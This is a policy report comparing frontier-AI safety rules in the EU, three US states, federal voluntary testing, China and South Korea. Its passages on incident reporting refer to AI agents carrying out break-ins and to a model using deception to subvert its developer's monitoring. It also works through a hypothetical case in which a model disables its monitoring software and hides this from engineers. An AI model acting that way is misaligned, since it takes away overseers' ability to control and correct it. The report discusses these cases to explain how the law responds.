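The AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before a model is released, whereas a company needs permission before it can sell a medicine. The Office can read the developer's framework months ahead, but it may not see the safety case for the finished model until launch day, or the full version until three weeks later.

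After launch, the company has to monitor how people use the model and give outside evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't punish evaluators who follow certain rules for publishing what they find, and it can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. According to METR, outside evaluators should also test each new frontier model, with at least 20 business days of access recommended. A company can skip this outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

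### How quickly companies must report incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

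A company gets twice as long to report a death as it does to report a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread while the company prepares its report. It can also take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the root cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed.

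The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The starting date can still be disputed. In the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, engineers saw the first signs in May 2026 but understood them only in July, so the five-day deadline could arguably run from either month. A weakness of the rule is that a company that investigates slowly gets more time, although signatories promise to look for incidents actively.

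### Who signed the Code

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since shrunk to 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI aren't on the list either.

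A company that refuses the Code must still follow the Act. Meta, for example, has to meet Articles 53 and 55 by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". The European Commission expects such companies to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

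A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore mainly faces extra paperwork and closer attention. Refusing may still be worthwhile if the company dislikes a particular promise, such as giving outsiders a version of its model with few safeguards. But the Code still has some influence on the company, because it has to explain every difference between its own approach and the Code.

Signing the Code has modest benefits. The Commission concentrates on whether a signatory follows the Code, and in the first year it treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A signatory can withdraw at any time. But following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. Only following a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, would do that.

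### Older models and the 2026 amendments

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. A model released in July 2025 therefore got two more years to comply than one released a month later. The extra time matters less because developers replace their models so often that many of the older ones will have few users by then.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Frontier developers' duties under Articles 52 to 55 did not change, nor did the 2027 deadline for older models.

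The amendments changed only one paragraph of Articles 51 to 56. They removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Such approval might have given the Code some weight against companies that hadn't signed. The Commission can still set common rules for Articles 53 and 55 under another part of Article 56, but that part is meant for cases where a code is missing or inadequate. As long as the Commission considers the present Code adequate, the Code probably won't become compulsory for Meta.

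The amendments had more effect on developers' products. If the same company or corporate group makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises the chatbot, with some exceptions. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for that purpose, as well as general tools if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider hasn't added reasonable safeguards.

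### Does the Act cover models that nobody can buy?

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to models that a company is still testing or uses only internally.

The case for a narrow reading starts with the definition in Article 3(63), which excludes "AI models that are used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and adds that Article 2(8) takes research and development out of the Act's scope.

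Several other passages support a broad reading. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to address risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that recitals 114 and 115, which explain the purpose of the rules, extend the risk and security duties to the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

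The answer probably depends on what the company does with the model:

- **It is training the model for release in the EU.** Here the broad reading is much stronger. Article 52 requires notification as soon as the company knows it will pass the threshold, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before the launch.
- **It uses the model only internally, but to provide its products.** The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it in internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". An unreleased model that writes code for a chatbot with European customers might qualify. The company could reply that human engineers could do the same work, but this gets less convincing as AI takes over more of the programming.
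- **It uses the model only for research and never releases it.** The definition favours the narrow reading, while recital 97 points the other way. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the company would have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply.

Andrš's argument that EU law may cover models a company never releases is therefore stronger for the second case than for the third. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

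The dispute matters a bit less for companies that signed the Code. They have agreed to manage risks during development, and to stop developing or using a model if the risks become unacceptable. But they have to give the AI Office a Model Report only when they put a model on the market. If a company kept its most capable model to itself, the office could receive the company's general framework but no account of that model's dangers.

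The break-ins by OpenAI's agents happened during training and testing. This is a good reason for legislators to cover internal models clearly, but it is weaker evidence that they have already done so.

### Is the law too heavy, too vague or too trusting?

Critics say the rules are burdensome. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *EU AI Act* that the Code's detailed instructions on compliance and audits may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. A company that has spent years building its own safety process may have to reorganise it without making anything safer.

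The drafters tried to limit the burden of compliance. Small companies can file shorter reports, and a company can reuse earlier assessments that still fit. The cost of compliance also looks small next to the cost of training a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros, and the largest developers spend far more. As computing gets cheaper, this training cost will fall and compliance will look more expensive by comparison, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

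Vagueness is a harder problem. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" measures as those "suitable and necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, but an engineer can't tell from this when to stop testing. Latham & Watkins point out that the Code also leaves the criteria for a serious incident open. The best defence of this vagueness is that a precise list of tests would be out of date within months, and companies would then pass old tests instead of looking for new dangers. This is a good argument for flexible testing methods but a much weaker one for incidents, because a company with two days to file a report needs to know whether the event counts as serious.

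Vague rules can also favour the developer. A developer with good lawyers can argue that its testing was "appropriate", and the AI Office would have to explain why it wasn't.

The most serious objection is that the system relies on what developers say about themselves. Each developer estimates its own training compute, chooses its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether it passed. A developer under pressure to launch could set its tiers too high, and its Model Report would still look complete.

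The Code does make this harder. The company has to justify its tiers in writing, and the AI Office can ask for many more test samples than the first five. Outside evaluators can publish results that contradict the company's, and employees can report problems directly to the office through an online whistleblower tool. So a false report would leave evidence that somebody might find. This is a real improvement on the earlier voluntary policies, but these checks are more useful for catching a company that lies than one that is honestly wrong about its model.

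They also require officials who can read a long technical report and see what is missing. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office must have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the number of specialists it can hire still depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

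## What do US states and the federal government require?

In the United States, most of a frontier developer's legal duties come from laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied most of its wording. The federal government tests models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

The 200-billion-parameter model described earlier falls below the three states' shared threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If its developer trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, California's requirements will depend on whether the developer has enough revenue to count as a "large" frontier developer.

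| Subject | Every frontier developer must | A large one must also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | (no duty) | Write, publish and follow one |
| New models | Publish basic facts at release | Summarise its risk assessments and their results |
| Internal use | (no duty) | Send the state summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the state | (same duty) |
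| Public statements | Not mislead people about catastrophic risk | Not mislead people about whether it follows its framework |
| Staff | Not punish safety staff who report dangers | Run an anonymous reporting channel |

Small frontier developers have duties under SB 53, but only large ones face its civil penalties.

### What a developer must publish

The law lists ten topics that a company's safety framework must cover, according to AGORA's copy of the text. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it reviews these steps before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The remaining two topics are how the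 company uses standards and how it updates the framework.

California lets a company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, then holds it to what it wrote. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is hard to break. The company must review its framework at least once a year, and it can weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

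The transparency report is due before or at the release of a new model. A small frontier developer's report is a short document that lists the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. As in the EU, the developer does not need government approval of the report before releasing the model.

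Companies may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

California requires no transparency report for a model that only the company's own staff use, because "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public records law. California's rule still provides for more reporting on internal models than the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

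The ban on misleading statements covers only "materially" false or misleading ones. It also excuses a company whose statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### What counts as catastrophic

Most of these duties depend on one definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

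- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense).
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused together with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in share value doesn't count as loss of property.

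This definition is narrow. It excludes a model that harms thousands of people one at a time, because the harm has to come from a single incident. It may also exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal steers the model step by step, because a human is supervising the model, even though the damage to the victims would be the same.

A critical safety incident, which a developer must report, is any of the following:

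1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

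Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's best model and nobody was hurt, the first item wouldn't require the developer to tell California. That is hard to defend, because a state would want to know about such a theft well before the thief used the model.

The exception for evaluations makes more sense. Safety researchers deliberately set up situations that could lead a model to deceive them, and a company that had to report every time this happened would have a reason to stop running such tests. But the developer also makes the first judgment about whether deception outside a test "materially" increased the risk, and it may well prefer to conclude that it didn't.

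### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

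A company can't retaliate against such an employee or use a contract to keep them quiet. If the employee sues and shows that reporting was probably a contributing factor in, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not see it.

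The main limit on the whistleblower protections is that they apply only to "covered employees". An engineer who works on making models faster and notices something alarming isn't one, and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the reporting rules do. They cover foundation models of any size, and they count the theft of weights if it damages property. This widens the group of protected employees a little, without making the company report more incidents.

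### What New York adds

New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Pozza, Scott and White still call some of its provisions a "marked departure" from California's law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

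One of these is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. Another is registration. From 1 January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contact people and main owners. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if something important changes.

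A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI, which is still private, would therefore have to tell New York much more about its investors than Anthropic would after its stock market listing. The state loses little information from this difference, because securities law already makes public companies disclose their big shareholders.

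Registration gives the state a public list of the companies it supervises. It isn't a license in the usual sense, because the act sets no safety test that a model must pass before the office accepts a statement. Large developers also share the cost of running the office, so its budget depends less on political support in the legislature than the AI Office's budget depends on political support in the EU.

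The most important change may be the office's power to make rules. It can consider requiring developers to report more, such as information after an incident, or to submit their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. New York could therefore require more in 2028 without a new statute, so companies can't yet be sure what they will have to do.

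Smaller changes also favor the regulator. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and the developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. But the amended act has no whistleblower section.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law copies New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and cost-sharing, but requires large developers to renew their registration every year. It also protects whistleblowers, as California does.

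The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a new requirement that every large developer hire an independent third party to audit it once a year. This starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

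Auditors get access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises without taking copies. They report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to make the report public, in redacted form and with a summary.

An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, but doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. For example, if the framework allows the company to release a model that can help build a bioweapon once a vice-president signs off, the auditor checks that the vice-president signed off. An audit would still catch a company that skips tests it has promised to run, which nobody outside the company can reliably do now.

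It's unclear who will do this work. Few people outside the developers know how to test frontier models. An auditor who depends on one client's fee also has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed in advance. Financial auditing has long had this conflict of interest.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; framework and audits on 1 January 2028 |
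| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who sets the schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer, if reasonable | The office must agree to changes | The agency must agree to changes |

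### A serious incident on a Monday

Suppose staff at a large developer use one of its models in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 7 February 2028, engineers discover that, outside any test, the model has been switching off the software that monitors it and hiding this from them. They conclude that the model could do the same during a cyberattack, which materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, so this is the fourth kind of critical safety incident.

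| Deadline | Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 February, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police | Only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Thursday 10 February, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Always |
| Thursday 10 February, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | Always |
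| Tuesday 22 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | Always |

The 24-hour rule is the same in all three states. Each report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a brief description in plain language. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the company was using the model internally. Developers may send corrections or new information later but don't have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must provide regular updates and a final report.

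The deadlines are less clear if the engineers are unsure on Monday and reach a firm conclusion only on Wednesday at 9 a.m. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If Monday's logs were enough for that, the report is still due on Thursday. New York's act includes the same test, but alternatively counts the 72 hours from the company's "determination" that an incident occurred, so a lawyer could argue that the report is due on Saturday. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which could mean either day. A cautious company would file in all three states on Thursday, so California's longer deadline would make no practical difference.

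New York's act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If the same thing happened to a prototype that ran only in California and that nobody in New York used, the company might have no obligations under the act.

The public would probably hear little about this, because the reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. Each state will publish a yearly summary without names, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. An incident in February 2028 could take almost a year to appear, and because there are so few developers, officials may have to leave out many details to keep the company anonymous.

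### Trust but verify

Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. AI changes so fast that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The state should therefore let companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, but require them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

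People with quite different politics accept some form of mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure without setting technical requirements or requiring approval before release, but raises concerns about how the law defines a frontier model.

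Others think SB 53 relies too much on trust. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects California to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

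The text of SB 53 mostly supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services receives the company's own summaries, and the act doesn't let it demand the tests behind them, question engineers or examine a model. Whistleblowing is a real check, but it requires someone to notice the problem and be willing to risk their career.

Illinois's audits answer part of this criticism. Ziosi and colleagues also accept that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on their report have since taken related jobs, including two of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, now at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser, Dean Ball, now at OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, and their conclusions aren't especially favorable to developers, so the moves show how small the field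 is more than they discredit the report.

"Trust but verify" is a reasonable plan for the first few years of a law if the state uses what it learns. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. But the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

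### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The federal government has no statute like SB 53. It has agreements with developers, and an executive order.

Five developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024. A developer can decline to sign, and CAISI can't stop a release if it finds something worrying.

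President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and then sets up a system for the government to see powerful models early. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it is the first order to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI systems. The law firm Pillsbury describes roughly these steps:

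1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The benchmarks are classified.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.

The order's main purpose is cybersecurity. The government, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators are meant to find and repair software weaknesses together (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order states that it doesn't create a mandatory system of licenses, permits or clearance before release.

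The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers the NSA a week seems to meet the scheme's terms. A week may be enough to run prepared tests, but not to look for unexpected abilities.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to work out the details (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). They finished the framework in August, but the White House didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allied governments because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models.

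Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework. The benchmarks may need to stay secret, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help people train models for it, but this is a poor reason to hide the procedure. Leaving out open-source developers also makes little sense for safety. They can't recall a model after release, so testing it beforehand matters most for them.

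Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Legally it isn't one, because a developer can release a model without asking anyone, but the term is more convincing as a description of the choice developers face. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Claude models, and OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has watched this will probably volunteer. Taft's lawyers also expect that taking part may become an industry norm.

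State law makes the federal tests slightly more visible. A large developer's transparency report must summarize how much third-party evaluators were involved, so the public should be able to learn whether outsiders examined a model, even if the detailed findings stay secret.

### The attempts to override state laws

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. CSIS attributes this opposition to worries that too much regulation would discourage AI development.

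An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, which lawyers call preemption, or a court can strike the law down, for instance because it burdens trade between states too heavily. SB 53 does not apply where Congress has preempted it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for military work, if an agency's contract forbids a disclosure that SB 53 requires.

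All three states also allow equivalent federal rules to replace some or all of their own. New York, like California, can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal regime in place of its whole act, but only if that regime includes independent audits. A developer that wants to avoid dealing with three sets of state rules therefore has a reason to support a federal law that requires audits, and OpenAI's federal proposal includes them.

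### Is a patchwork of state laws workable?

The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Each new state adds an office to deal with, more paperwork and more lawyers, none of which makes a model safer. Conflicting rules would be worse, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a separate one for Illinois.

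This is a weak argument against the three laws that exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share a "core regulatory template", and their definitions are worded almost identically. A company can satisfy all three states by publishing one framework on its website with the detail that New York requires, and by reporting incidents within the shortest deadline. The remaining requirements are two registrations, one audit and some fees, which are a small burden for a company with at least half a billion dollars in revenue.

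The three states also have enough customers to set a standard for everyone. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Frontier developers are unlikely to give up that market to avoid writing a framework, and once a framework is online, people in other states, such as Texas, can read it too. They might reasonably complain that they never voted for the legislators who wrote the rules.

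The argument is stronger for future laws. New York's office can add requirements, and CSIS mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also build on safety frameworks. If each state sets its own thresholds or tests, the laws will diverge and costs will rise. A single federal law would then be better for nearly everyone, provided it is at least as strict as the laws it replaces. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the only checks left before release would be voluntary testing and a framework that the White House hadn't published.

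### Bills that could change the rules

The Senate bill under negotiation in September 2026 would replace state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that none of the three states has. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is before the House of Representatives.

California's AB 1 and SB 27 are newly introduced and create no duties yet. Both houses of the legislature must still pass them, and the governor must sign them. An ordinary California law takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so a bill signed in autumn 2027 would normally apply from 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audits begin.

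## What do China, South Korea and international pledges require?

Unlike developers in California, developers in China must ask officials before launching a chatbot for the public. South Korea's law is closer to the European and American ones. The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Dumfries House Principles of 2026 are pledges with no legal force.

### Opening a public AI service in China

China regulates AI through separate rules rather than a single law. Work on a comprehensive law stalled, according to Caixin Global (2025). The most important rules for companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China.

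Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or "mobilise" society. A chatbot open to everyone nearly always qualifies. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers, and writes up the results.
2. It files these with the cyberspace office of its province, which can test the service itself.
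3. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), decides whether to accept the filing, and publishes a list of the services it has accepted.

Article 17 doesn't explicitly require all this before launch, but the CAC has applied it that way, so the filing works much like a licence. A company that only builds on a model already on the list goes through a lighter registration.

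The Interim Measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from generating content such as obscenity, incitement to overthrow the state, or the promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred. Training data must come from lawful sources, and the company needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report the matter to the authorities.

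TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets numerical thresholds for these rules. A company should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. At least 90% of the model's answers to a set of test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless ones, which include questions about China's political system and history. This limit on refusals keeps companies from passing with a model that won't discuss China at all.

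China's labelling rules have applied since September 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video need a label that people can notice, and the file must contain hidden information identifying the company whose service produced it. A user can ask for a copy without the label, but the company must make the user responsible for labelling it and must keep a record for six months.

### The 2026 changes to the Cybersecurity Law

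China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, the law's first on AI, reads more like industrial policy than regulation. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power. The state also promises better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but the article gives developers no specific new duty.

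The higher fines matter more. If an ordinary network operator neglects its security duties and the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak, the maximum fine is now 2 million yuan (about $286,000), up from 100,000. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million. The law also now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. Previously, it covered activity abroad only if it harmed critical infrastructure.

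### The Chinese state and its developers

The CAC is the main enforcer, together with the industry ministry, the police and other departments. It can inspect a service and make the company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. The CAC is also a Communist Party office under another name. That office was one of two main drafters of the Cybersecurity Law amendment, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, so the same body helps write the rules and enforces them.

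In the United States, a developer can refuse the government's terms and sue, as Anthropic did. A Chinese company can also sue a government agency, but it has good reason not to if it needs the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to approve its next product.

Chinese developers still have some influence. The CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, would have required accurate training data and given companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. After companies and academics commented, the final version required only efforts to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

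Because of that exemption, DeepSeek needs approval to open a chatbot to the public, but the Interim Measures don't require it to assess whether a model it uses internally could escape its control. Even for public services, they don't explicitly require tests for help with biological weapons. The Chinese state has far more control than the American government over when a product launches and over its political content, but this doesn't amount to stricter rules on catastrophic risk.

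### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers AI systems anywhere in the world if they affect people or markets in Korea. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes Korea as the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier AI. This is true only if the EU isn't counted, because its duties for models with systemic risk took effect in August 2025.

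The act's term for a frontier model is "high-performance AI". A model must meet all of these conditions, according to Eichen, whose legal analysis covers the act and the ministry's guidelines:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have a widespread and significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The compute threshold is in the implementing rules, not the act, so the government can change it without a new law. The 200-billion-parameter model from earlier would be exempt. A successor trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would meet the first condition, but its developer could still dispute whether it meets the other two.

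In South Korea, a developer of high-performance AI must run a risk management programme throughout the model's life. It must identify risks from research, past incidents and attempts to make the model misbehave, and update its written findings every quarter. People outside the development, business and marketing teams must assess how serious each risk is. The developer must then reduce the risks and repeat the assessment to check that its measures worked. It must send its documentation to the Ministry of Science and ICT within three months of determining that the model qualifies, and again within a month if a change makes the model riskier.

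The developer also needs a dedicated team for safety incidents. It has 24 hours after learning of an incident to tell the ministry, seven days to describe its first response, and 15 days to report how it resolved the problem. The last deadline looks too short for a frontier model, given how long OpenAI took to understand its agents' break-ins.

Korea's examples of safety incidents include illegal output, leaks of personal information and loss of control. A leak of a million users' private conversations would probably have to be reported in Korea, but it wouldn't be a critical safety incident in California, because nobody would have been killed or injured. However, the Korean guidelines aren't legally binding, and developers write their own criteria for recognising an incident, so two companies could treat the same leak differently.

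Companies that offer generative AI to Korean users must also tell them in advance that they are using AI, and label its output. Realistic fake images, audio and video must carry a notice that people can see or hear. Under the guidelines, a video should show a logo throughout.

### Local representatives, fines and the grace period

A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of these thresholds:

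- total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million users a day in Korea during the last three months of the previous year

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The representative answers the ministry's questions and is legally responsible for safety reports, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). When the ministry presented its plans in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* gave OpenAI and Google as examples. Any large frontier developer would easily meet the revenue threshold, though it could open a Korean office instead of appointing a representative.

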